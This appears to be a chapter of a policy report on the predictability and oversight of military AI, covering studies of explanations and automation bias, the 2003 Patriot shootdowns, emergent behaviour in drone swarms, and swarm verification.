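Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), at Oregon State University, which had received money from DARPA's explainable AI programme, tested explanations on 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, they describe how participants watched a program play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted what the program would attack and then saw its choice. One group saw no explanations, a second saw heat maps, a third saw bars showing each part of the expected reward, and a fourth saw both.

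At the end, people who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions of how the program worked than people who had seen neither. But no group got better at predicting the program's choices as the game went on, and no group was consistently ahead. When the program did something counterintuitive, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, all four groups predicted no better than chance. At three decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. At one of these, the program attacked the enemy with the lowest health, which people without explanations could guess easily. Some people with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account and guessed wrong.

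The group with both explanations also needed much more time. It ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Everyone had at least eight minutes per decision, whereas a weapon's supervisor may have eight seconds.

The reward bars did reveal a fault. The program predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy. This error was left over from training, when the program had sometimes attacked at random. Only eight participants noticed it, and all of them had seen the bars. This supports Wood's view that explanations are more useful to engineers than to operators, since an engineer can spend a week looking for such faults before anyone uses the weapon.

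### How an explanation can make wrong advice convincing

Many earlier experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these experiments was usually far better at the task than the people it advised. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 51% right, the AI alone got 87%, and people with the AI's help got 75%. Explanations had helped mainly by getting people to defer to the AI, which would have done better still on its own.

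Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the answer. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words got 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, even when a researcher wrote or selected them by hand.

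On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the overall result averaged these two effects together. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on it less.

An explanation of this kind presents the evidence for the software's answer, even when that answer is wrong. If a recogniser mistakes a crane lorry for a rocket launcher, the heat map may highlight the long boom. The heat map is accurate about what raised the score, but it can lead the supervisor to see something like a launch tube and miss the building firm's name on the door. An explanation may also make the software seem more competent than it is, whatever the explanation contains.

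Overall accuracy can conceal the harm this does. Take 100 vehicles that a recogniser has labelled "military", of which 80 are military and 20 are civilian. A supervisor decides which of them to approve as targets:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles approved, of 80 | 68 | 72 |
| Civilian vehicles approved, of 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 78 | 78 |

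These invented figures follow the pattern in the beer reviews. With explanations, the supervisor is right just as often but approves attacks on four more civilian vehicles. An army that measured only the share of correct decisions would conclude that the explanations did no harm.

Bansal and colleagues tried to correct this by also showing reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with low-confidence advice less often, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. Someone who distrusts the AI's answer still has to work out the right one. This design also gives no warning when the AI is confident and wrong.

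### Cadets, civilians and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

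People with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer after its advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that this group did so about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for people with the most. The researchers suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, though, because about half of the advice was right. Respondents had identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly during practice, barely better than chance, so some may have changed their answers because they had little faith in their own guesses.

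*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. In the easier rounds, in which a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, adjusted for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

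This is encouraging for armies, but the reason for the difference is unclear. The cadets had military training and courses on AI. They also took the survey three years after the civilians, by which time far more people had used AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This is poor evidence that cadets ignore good advice, or that training fails to cure excessive distrust, because the figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The totals reported match the number of easy rounds with any AI advice.

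The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still being tested. The description made little difference to the civilians. Armies want operators to pay attention to test records, and the cadets did so in response to a single sentence that didn't explain any particular identification. However, the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong just as often as the one described as still being tested.

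Neither survey gave participants explanations, so together they show how readily people follow wrong advice without one, but not whether explanations would make soldiers better or worse at catching mistakes.

### Feeling able to predict a system

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a questionnaire for measuring how predictable a system seems to its users. Users rate six statements from 1 to 7, and their score is the average. Two statements concern whether they have seen enough of the system to predict it, two whether it behaves consistently and for discernible reasons, and two whether they can tell what it will do.

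The researchers then compared this feeling with people's actual ability to predict. They showed 200 people a simple program that added up a score for each word to judge whether a restaurant review was positive. It made systematic mistakes, such as classifying "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants saw 20 examples and then predicted how the program would classify new sentences. Some saw the importance of each word as a heat map, some saw the same numbers as a bar chart, and some saw neither. For two groups without explanations, the researchers added random noise to the word scores, which made the program less consistent.

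People who saw heat maps rated the program as more predictable than people who saw bar charts did, but they were no better at predicting it. Noise made people's predictions worse without making the program seem any less predictable. Across all participants, how well people felt they could predict the program had almost no correlation with how well they did predict it (0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). When the researchers allowed for other factors, people who felt more able to predict the program made somewhat better predictions, and people who trusted it more made worse ones.

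The explanations displayed the same word scores that the program added up to reach its decisions, so unfaithful explanations cannot be the cause. More likely, people could judge the reviews for themselves and assumed that the program would give the same answers. In a separate study, a made-up system sorted coloured shapes into arbitrary classes, and people's ratings did reflect how predictable it was. Weapon operators are more like the people who read the reviews, because they know what a tank looks like and may assume that the recogniser will identify one as they would.

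An army can therefore test operational predictability by showing a crew new scenes, asking what the weapon will do in each, and counting the correct answers. It shouldn't take the crew's confidence as proof. It could use the same test to find out whether the gut feelings that Wood's proposed handlers form over months with a system are reliable as well as strong.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

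On 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and so would have threatened the battery itself. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the inquiry had found the battery was following its rules for self-defence.

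The Patriot's screen shows the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, so the crew would have seen a symbol for a missile instead of the evidence behind it. They had two other ways to check, but neither worked. The battery could send a coded signal asking an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, but the Tornado did not answer properly. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure in the aircraft's identification equipment, which seemed to the aircrew to be working normally. The battery might also have consulted other units, but vital parts of its communications system were still on their way to the Gulf. Accounts of the case say that it was therefore operating in "autonomous mode", which apparently means that it was cut off from the wider network, not that it chose targets without people.

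*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a UNIDIR study (Puscas, 2022), reports that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. This implies that the system would have fired unless somebody objected. But US Central Command found that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That sounds more like a decision to shoot, and it is unclear which account is more accurate.

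Two more incidents followed within weeks. According to Fox News, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot attacked the radar in response. In April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Nathan White. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18% of Patriot engagements during the invasion were against friendly aircraft, which fits the reported totals of two friendly aircraft and nine Iraqi missiles shot down.

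The inquiries blamed the system and its organisation more than the individual operators. Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case. The British board found no single cause, and the Aviation Safety Network's list of the contributory factors it identified includes the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules of engagement, crew training, the battery's isolation and the routing of aircraft. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriots had been given too much autonomy and that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The board also criticised the identification systems and the failure to combine data from different sensors. It called the problem "not exactly a surprise" in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

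Crews had also lost some of the skills they needed to question the computer's output. For 12 years the Army had trained Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and their ability to keep track of everything else in the air had declined, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

An on-screen explanation of the classification would probably not have saved the Tornado, because it would have made the error more convincing. The operators might have read that the object's speed, height and course matched a missile's and that it had not identified itself as friendly, all of which could have been true.

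A display of the information the system lacked might have helped more. It could have reminded the crew that they had no link to other radars, that a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would also fail to answer, and that jets were returning to a base nearby. But a crew with ten seconds and little training in doubting the computer might still have fired.

An explanation would have been most useful before the war. The classification criteria were among the causes, so reviewers who compared the criteria for missiles with the flight paths of returning jets might have found that they overlapped. Because the criteria were explicit, reviewers could have simply read them. With a neural network, they would have had to run experiments to find out what made it classify an aircraft as a missile.

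### What to put on the screen

Experts can disagree about whether a crew trusted its machine too much or too little, even decades later. Puscas and Wood both blame the Vincennes disaster partly on the crew's overconfidence in their combat system. Kahn and colleagues use the same case as an example of people rejecting good advice, because in their account the system had correctly identified the airliner. Designers would encourage crews to doubt the system more if they accepted the first account, and to trust it more if they accepted the second.

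Puscas writes that an interface should let operators observe what the weapon is doing, anticipate what it will do next, and redirect or stop it. Since 2012, American policy has called for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But a simple screen can hide complexity without reducing it. For example, the label "87% probability of legitimate target" is easy to read, but the operator can't learn from it whether 87% is enough or what else the object might be.

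A good display can't keep people alert for hours when nothing happens, and the more reliable a system is, the less prepared they are for its rare failures. Puscas reports suggestions for giving operators tasks, such as searching for particular objects or checking anomalies.

Designers also decide what happens if the operator does nothing. A weapon that fires unless the operator vetoes the shot will attack when the operator is too distracted or confused to respond, while one that needs approval will hold fire. Holding fire is the safer default near civilians, but it may not be for a ship under missile attack.

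Explanations may also shift blame. Puscas warns that if a system seemed fully transparent, responsibility for an error could fall entirely on the operator. For example, an army could point out that the screen had highlighted a bus's roof rack in red, even if the operator had only four seconds to look at it.

### From the laboratory to combat

Experiments like these can show that an explanation changed people's decisions, because researchers can give the same advice with and without it and know the right answer. Soldiers would probably show some of the same effects, such as a tendency to accept advice that comes with a plausible reason. The effects are much less likely to be the same size, because soldiers may be under fire or short of sleep, unlike the students who watched the strategy game or the people who judged beer reviews.

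Laboratory studies may either exaggerate or understate the problem. Trained crews may catch mistakes that students miss, as the cadets' results suggest. But crews may also have orders to trust the system, and Kahn and colleagues point out that such orders could cause errors even if no individual operator is biased. The aircraft surveys also could not measure how often people fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

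Armies could run better experiments with their own crews in simulators, but this would be difficult because mistakes are rare. If operators approve 10% of a recogniser's wrong recommendations with one display and 15% with another, testers would need about 700 wrong recommendations per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the recogniser is wrong once in 100 times, that means about 70,000 decisions per display.

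Testers can plant extra mistakes to save time, but this changes the behaviour they want to measure. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people accept more wrong advice from a system that is always highly accurate than from one whose accuracy varies. A crew that sees a mistake every ten minutes in the simulator will probably stay more alert than a crew that has not seen one for six months.

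## Why predictable agents can form an unpredictable swarm

A crew that can predict what one drone will do may be unable to predict what fifty will do together. Each machine in a swarm reacts to its neighbours while they react to it, so the group may do something that isn't written into any single machine's program. Engineers call this emergent behaviour. A few hand-written rules are enough to produce it, without neural networks or learning.

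### Flocks without a leader

The classic example comes from computer animation. Plotting the path of every bird in a flock is tedious, so Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, instead gave each simulated bird three rules, in order of priority:

1. Avoid collisions with nearby birds.
2. Match their speed and direction.
3. Stay close to them.

In Reynolds's flocking simulation, no bird leads and none has information about the whole flock, yet the birds move together. Reynolds wrote the rules himself but could not tell in advance how a simulation would turn out, and he spent a lot of time trying to get "uncooperative flocks to move as intended". A swarm can therefore be hard to predict even if each member is fully explainable.

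In 1995 a group of physicists reduced flocking to a single rule. In the model of Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, points move across a square at constant speed. At each step, every point takes the average direction of all the points within a fixed distance, itself included, and adds a random error:

new direction = average direction nearby + random error between −η/2 and +η/2

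The number η sets the amount of noise. To measure order, the physicists added up all the velocities as arrows and divided the length of the result by what it would be if every arrow pointed the same way:

vₐ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (N × v)

Here N is the number of points and v is their speed. If four points all head north, vₐ is 1. If three head north and one heads south, vₐ is 0.5, and if two head north and two head south, vₐ is 0.

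In one run, 300 points were spread far apart and made errors of up to 3 degrees either way. They formed separate groups that headed in different directions. When the physicists packed the points 25 times as densely, all of them moved the same way. At half that density and with errors of up to 57 degrees, they moved almost at random.

The change from disorder to common motion is steep. For a very large, sparse system, Vicsek and colleagues estimated that common motion appears once η falls below about 2.9 radians, which means errors of up to 83 degrees either way. Just below that value, order grows roughly as

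vₐ ∝ (2.9 − η)^0.45

If the curve is scaled so that vₐ is 1 without noise, cutting the noise η from 2.9 to 2.8 raises vₐ from 0 to 0.22. Cutting it again to 2.7 adds only 0.08. Adding points while the noise stays the same can also turn disorder into common motion.

In a drone swarm, wind, poor sensors or jamming could raise the noise, and losses could lower the density. A swarm that holds together on the test range might lose its common direction in slightly worse conditions, even though every drone still follows its rule.

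Physicists have disputed whether the change between ordered and disordered motion is gradual or abrupt. Vicsek and colleagues thought it was gradual, and *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) describes simulations in which it stayed gradual with up to 131,044 points. But *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018) reports that later work showed the change to be abrupt and the system's state to depend on its history. Engineers would prefer a gradual change, because order would start to fall before it disappeared. If the change is abrupt and depends on history, a swarm scattered by jamming could stay scattered even after the jamming eases to a level at which the swarm used to fly together.

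### Feedback, delay and chaos

Flocking depends on feedback. If a few neighbouring points happen to head north-east, the points around them turn that way, which turns still more points. Small random errors near the start determine which direction the flock takes. Someone who knows the rule, the noise and the density can predict that a flock will form, but not where it will go. An army would give a real swarm a destination, but similar feedback could determine other choices, such as which of two convoys it attacks.

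Feedback can also jam a swarm. Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, simulated a warehouse in which robots carry goods along rails. Deliveries rose with arrivals up to about 10,000 arrivals an hour. Beyond that, some runs jammed almost completely while others with identical settings ran at full capacity. Robots that blocked a rail delayed others, which then blocked more rails. In a simulation of robots pushing objects to a goal, groups of about six performed best, and groups of ten or more similarly tended either to succeed or to fail badly.

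Averaging the runs hides this split. If a system delivers everything in half of its runs and nothing in the other half, the average is 50%, a result that no single run produces. Kuckling and colleagues also warn that an overcrowded system may run well for a long time before it collapses. A weapon swarm with this fault could pass every trial that ended before the collapse.

Delay causes trouble even with two machines. Suppose a drone is 8 metres too far behind another and, every second, corrects half of the error it measures. With up-to-date measurements, the error shrinks to 4 metres, then 2, then 1. Now suppose the measurements are three seconds old:

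new error = current error − ½ × error three seconds ago

The drone reaches the right position after two seconds, but it keeps correcting an error that no longer exists. After five seconds it is 10 metres too close, and after twelve it is 12 metres too far away. Drones meant to fly less than 10 metres apart would have collided within the first five seconds.

*Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (2013) found such oscillations in simulated swarms and reduced them with a friction-like term, but the swarm then took longer to reach its target. In simulations of 300 agents, *Delay Induced Instabilities in Self-Propelling Swarms* (2007) found that noise could make a travelling swarm circle on the spot, and that a communication delay could then destabilise the circling. *Optimal flock formation induced by agent heterogeneity* (Montanari, 2025) shows that, with delays, a mixture of different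 machines can settle into a flock in cases where identical machines cannot.

Some swarms are unpredictable even without noise or delay. At the US Naval Research Laboratory, Kamimoto, Hindes and Schwartz (2023), in *The Chaotic Milling Behaviors of Interacting Swarms After Collision*, simulated two swarms of 50 agents that collide and then circle a common centre. When the agents repelled each other weakly, the motion repeated regularly, and four basic patterns accounted for 95% of it. When the repulsion was about 75% stronger, it took about 140 patterns to account for the same share, and a standard test indicated that the motion was chaotic.

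In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. If an error in a drone's estimated position doubles every five seconds, an error of one millimetre grows to about a metre in 50 seconds. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely, to within a micrometre, would extend the forecast by only another 50 seconds. Some features of a chaotic swarm can still be predictable. In the simulations by Kamimoto and colleagues, the centre of the combined swarm stayed in one place, so an observer could have predicted the group's location but not that of any one agent.

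A swarm's size also makes it hard to check. If a machine can be in 10 states, such as searching, tracking or returning, 20 machines have 10²⁰ joint states. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) adds that a property engineers have proved for a given number of robots may not hold if they add or remove one.

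This figure can overstate the difficulty of the task. If the drones are interchangeable and only the number in each state matters, there are about 10 million combinations, which a computer can check easily. This simplification doesn't work when it matters which drone is where, as it usually does if some are near houses.

### When every machine makes the same mistake

Armies might hope to make identification more reliable by letting several drones vote. Suppose each drone misidentifies an object 2% of the time and three of them decide by majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when two or all three are wrong:

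3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

But if the drones carry copies of one frozen network and have the same view, they all get the same objects wrong. The vote is then wrong 2% of the time, just like a single drone.

Real swarms would probably fall between these extremes, because the drones would see an object from different angles. If half of each drone's errors came from something all three share, such as snow in the training pictures, and the rest were independent, the majority would err about 1.03% of the time. That is about 10 mistakes in 1,000 encounters with civilian vehicles, compared with 1 for independent drones and 20 for identical ones with the same view. Adding more drones would barely help, because voting cannot remove the 1% error rate they share.

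Drones that pass on their judgements can spread one drone's mistake through the swarm. Suppose 20 drones approach a bus one after another, and each accepts the label it receives from the one before. If the first drone wrongly labels the bus a tank, the others will too. An operator sees 20 drones agree, which looks like overwhelming evidence, but only the first drone judged the bus for itself.

A mistake can also grow as it circulates. Imagine an area in which rocket launchers and lorries are equally common. Drone A's camera gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, that a lorry is a launcher. A sends this to drone B, whose view is blocked, and B sends it back. If A's program counts the returned message as a second, independent sighting, it multiplies the odds:

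4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%

If the same judgement returns again through drone C, the odds rise to 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. A weapon with a firing threshold of 98% would now attack, although only one camera has seen the lorry and its image has not changed.

Engineers can prevent this by labelling every message with the original sighting it came from, so that the software counts each sighting only once. The fix is simple, but testers who examined the drones one at a time might not notice that it was missing. In the swarm, each drone's recogniser would still behave exactly as it did in its own tests.

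### Half-broken robots

*On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2013) tested the common assumption that a swarm is robust because it has machines to spare. The experiment used ten small wheeled robots that had to reach an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect whether the beacon was shining on it, but not where the beacon was. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade did, and this difference moved the whole group towards the beacon. The effect required at least five robots.

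The researchers then made robots fail and measured how long the swarm took to leave them behind, averaging over ten runs for each case:

| Failure | Mean time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 seconds |
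| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 seconds; the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

A robot whose motors failed did much more harm than one that failed completely, which was just an obstacle. The robot with failed motors still sent out the signal that kept the group together, so it anchored the group, and healthy robots sometimes stayed behind with it. In the same way, a damaged sea drone whose radio still worked might hold a swarm beside a civilian harbour, although no drone was instructed to stop there.

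Adding robots makes this problem worse. A larger swarm is wider and, in this design, slower. Its width grows with the square root of the number of robots and its speed falls in the same proportion, so the time it needs to get away from a broken robot grows in direct proportion to the number of robots:

time ≈ 88 seconds × N

With 40 robots, that is almost an hour. If a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, four or five of the 40 will probably fail in that time. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that the swarm can cope if no more than a tenth of its robots fail, here four, and therefore estimated its reliability at 0.5. The same formula gives about 0.97 for ten robots.

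The figure for 40 robots comes from this model, since the experiments never used more than ten, and it applies to only one design. But it is enough to show that adding machines does not always make a swarm more dependable. Better robots help a great deal, since in the model, tripling the average time before a robot fails makes a swarm of 70 as reliable as a swarm of 20 was before.

Maintenance can help too. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) notes that many faults develop gradually, and reports that fixing them before a robot failed worked as well as or better than waiting until it failed in almost every test. This would help less in combat, where a shell fragment can disable a motor without warning.

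### Learning in a group

When machines learn together, each one adapts to others whose behaviour is also changing. Suppose attack drones and defending guns train against each other in a simulator. The drones learn to fly low, so the guns learn to aim low. The drones then do better by flying high, the guns adjust again, and the training may never settle.

*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) studied randomly generated games in which two players have many possible moves and learn from experience. In some games, both players settled on fixed strategies. In others, their strategies cycled or changed chaotically, in a way that was effectively random. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis and found that the range of conditions under which players' strategies settle shrinks to nothing as the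 number of players grows.

Random games are a poor model of a drone swarm, whose members share a goal and face the same physics, so these results do not show how often a real swarm would fail to settle. Engineers can also stop the changes by freezing the software. But if training was still cycling between behaviours, the behaviour they freeze depends on when they stop, so the same drones might fly low if frozen on Monday and high if frozen on Tuesday.

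Machines that have stopped learning can also fail when they meet machines they did not train with. Suppose one batch of drones learns to pass oncoming drones on the left and another learns to pass on the right. Drones from the same batch avoid each other, but drones from different batches steer into each other. *Never mind killer robots* (Yasseri, 2017) raises a similar worry about self-driving cars trained in Germany meeting cars trained in Italy at a junction.

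Learned group behaviour can be more robust than this. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) describes control programs that were evolved in simulation and then run on real robots on open water. In tests of gathering and spreading out, the swarm behaved similarly with four robots and with eight. These are small numbers, but the result shows that engineers can transfer learned swarm behaviour from simulation to real robots.

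### When swarms meet

An army can test its own swarm as a whole, but it can't test how that swarm will interact with an enemy's because it doesn't have the enemy's software.

Small differences can decide how such an encounter ends. In *Redirecting counter-moving swarms through collision*, Hindes, Prasad and colleagues (2026) simulated a swarm of red robots steering towards a swarm of blue ones, which steered away. Both swarms moved forward at 10 centimetres per second, and the red one also moved sideways. When its sideways speed was 5 centimetres per second, the swarms merged and moved off together. At 10 they separated after the collision, and at 6 they were close to the boundary between merging and separating.

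These researchers, also at the Naval Research Laboratory, could explain the outcomes mathematically. In another simulation, 10 robots heading left at 16 centimetres per second met 20 heading right at 5. If all the robots follow the same rules and the swarms merge, the combined swarm moves at the average of the velocities they were aiming for:

(20 × 5 − 10 × 16) / 30 = −2 centimetres per second

The minus sign means left, so ten robots turned twenty others around. *Interacting Swarm Sensing and Stabilization* (2021), an earlier study from the same laboratory, reports preliminary experiments in which two swarms of real micro-drones collided and began to circle together, broadly as its theory predicted. But these predictions depend on knowing the speeds and rules of both swarms. In war, each side would have to guess the other's speeds and rules, which the other side could change at short notice.

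A well-documented case of automated systems triggering one another comes from the stock market. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the US commission that regulates such trades, reports that on 6 May 2010 an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

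Other programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200, according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The selling program's rule was based on 9% of the contracts traded, regardless of how many the buyers kept, so trades that had absorbed about 200 contracts could prompt it to sell 2,430 more (9% of 27,000). Meanwhile, arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the falling futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. About 8,000 securities lost as much as 15% within minutes and then rebounded, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*.

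The selling program followed its rule, which was short enough for anyone to read. The danger came from its interaction with other programs that its users did not control. Weapons could get into similar loops. Suppose two automatic defences each fire two interceptors at every missile they detect, and each mistakes the other's interceptors for missiles. Unless somebody intervenes or the ammunition runs out, the tenth salvo after a single missile will contain 1,024 interceptors.

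The crash also shows how difficult investigations can be. Regulators had a large amount of trade data, but CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) records that they released their findings on 30 September, almost five months after the crash. Euromoney reports that some traders were still not convinced. Investigators of a clash between two swarms might have the logs of only one side.

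Automated systems can interfere with each other without being hostile. Yasseri and colleagues studied programs designed to improve Wikipedia by editing it, and found pairs that had undone each other's changes for years without anyone noticing. Allied armies that bought their swarms from different manufacturers could have similar trouble. Klare reports in *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?* that a US government commission on AI warned in 2021 of "untested complexities of interaction" between autonomous weapons, which it feared could escalate a conflict.

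### Predictable groups and deliberate surprise

The number of joint states grows exponentially as a system gains members. Yasseri writes that unpredictability does too, but this is not true of everything people want to predict. A balloon contains vastly more molecules than any swarm has drones, yet its pressure is easy to calculate because the molecules' individual movements average out.

A large swarm can be more predictable than a single drone, but only if its drones tend to fail for different reasons. If one drone has an 80% chance of reaching its target area, its commander can't be sure whether it will arrive. If 100 drones each have an independent 80% chance, between 72 and 88 of them will arrive about 95% of the time. But if the only danger is a jammer that stops either all of the drones or none, the commander can't predict the outcome any better with 100 drones than with one.

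Good design can also make a swarm recover predictably. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) simulated 65 robots and cut off either their vision or their wireless links for up to 30 seconds. In all 300 trials the swarm re-formed and continued its mission, never leaving more than three robots behind. By the statistical rule of three, the chance of a breakdown under those conditions is probably below 1%.

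Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022) that a swarm may become more reliable as a whole while its members become less predictable. If the drones can freely change roles and routes, the enemy has a harder time stopping them all. Trusilo concludes that critics and supporters of swarms can both be right, depending on whether they assess single drones or the whole group.

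The law of war applies to each attack, so a swarm that reliably destroys all 20 launchers in a valley may still be unacceptable if it also hits a bus in one mission out of five. Unpredictability matters much less if it only affects which drone attacks which launcher.

Some military writers value emergence because it is hard to predict. In *Forged at the Edge of Chaos* (2022), US Air Force officers Byrnes and Olson propose "emergent function weapons", made up of many simple devices that are useless by themselves. In one of their examples, thousands of small sensors perch in treetops and gradually gather wherever they detect engine exhaust, so that an aircraft can infer enemy positions from the density of the sensors. No device would need much power or computing. An enemy who captured one would find a long list of unlabelled settings, and the reasons for them would exist only in the laboratory.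 In 2023, when the Pentagon announced a programme to field thousands of autonomous machines, its deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said they would be "harder to plan for, harder to hit, harder to beat", according to Klare.

A swarm can surprise the enemy without surprising its user. For example, it could choose its routes at random and still attack only radars inside a fixed area. The secrecy that Byrnes and Olson describe is a more serious problem, because the swarm's own crew would find the same unlabelled settings that the enemy would. The crew would have to rely on the laboratory to tell them when the swarm might stop working. Byrnes and Olson expect even successful designs to work in some environments but not others, and most weapons to keep working in the ordinary way.

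Other American military thinkers have been wary. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) cites a Defense Science Board study which found that it is difficult to know in advance whether a group's adaptive responses will help or harm a mission. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, whose work for the RAND Corporation did much to popularise military swarming, doubted that real swarms should be fully autonomous and wanted someone to keep an overview of the battle.

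Klare has the more drastic fear that a swarm's "group-mind" might override its safeguards and go on fighting. Interaction alone does not give machines the power to do this. If every drone has a separate, working lock that stops it from firing outside a set area, the swarm can't fire outside that area, however strangely it behaves inside. But separate locks can't enforce limits that depend on what the whole group does. Each of 50 drones might correctly calculate that one small warhead on a bridge would do little harm to the houses nearby. If all 50 attack the bridge at once, the houses may be destroyed, although no drone has broken its own limit.

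## How far a swarm can be tested, explained and commanded

An article by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, states that the collective behaviour of swarms "cannot be validated and verified" and that using them may therefore violate international law. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, claims more narrowly that engineers cannot verify a swarm by verifying each member's program, but that verifying the swarm as a whole is "not fundamentally impossible".

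Researchers have proved properties of whole swarms, in some cases for any number of machines, but the proofs concern models much simpler than a weapon. Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation, which means finding out whether the system does its job in the real world, is less advanced because few researchers test swarms outdoors. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 recent papers on swarms. Only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and only 1% involved flying more than three drones.

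### Checking every possibility

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach. It either confirms that a rule always holds or gives a sequence of steps that breaks it. This is the strongest kind of evidence, but model checking works only for small groups because the number of joint states grows so fast as robots are added. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) reports that checking was feasible only for fewer than four robots when the models included probabilities and stayed close to the robots' real controllers.

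*Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) model-checked a system of five robots. The checker found that some combinations of speeds and waiting times led to collisions or congestion, and the same problems occurred when the researchers ran the robots' software in simulation. It found no fault with three other combinations, and the simulated robots all reached their destinations.

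A result for five robots may not hold for six. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) address this in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* with a simplified model that follows a few robots individually and records only which states the others occupy, not how many robots are in each. From this model they calculate a swarm size above which adding robots can no longer change whether a property holds, so a checker needs to examine only one swarm of that size.

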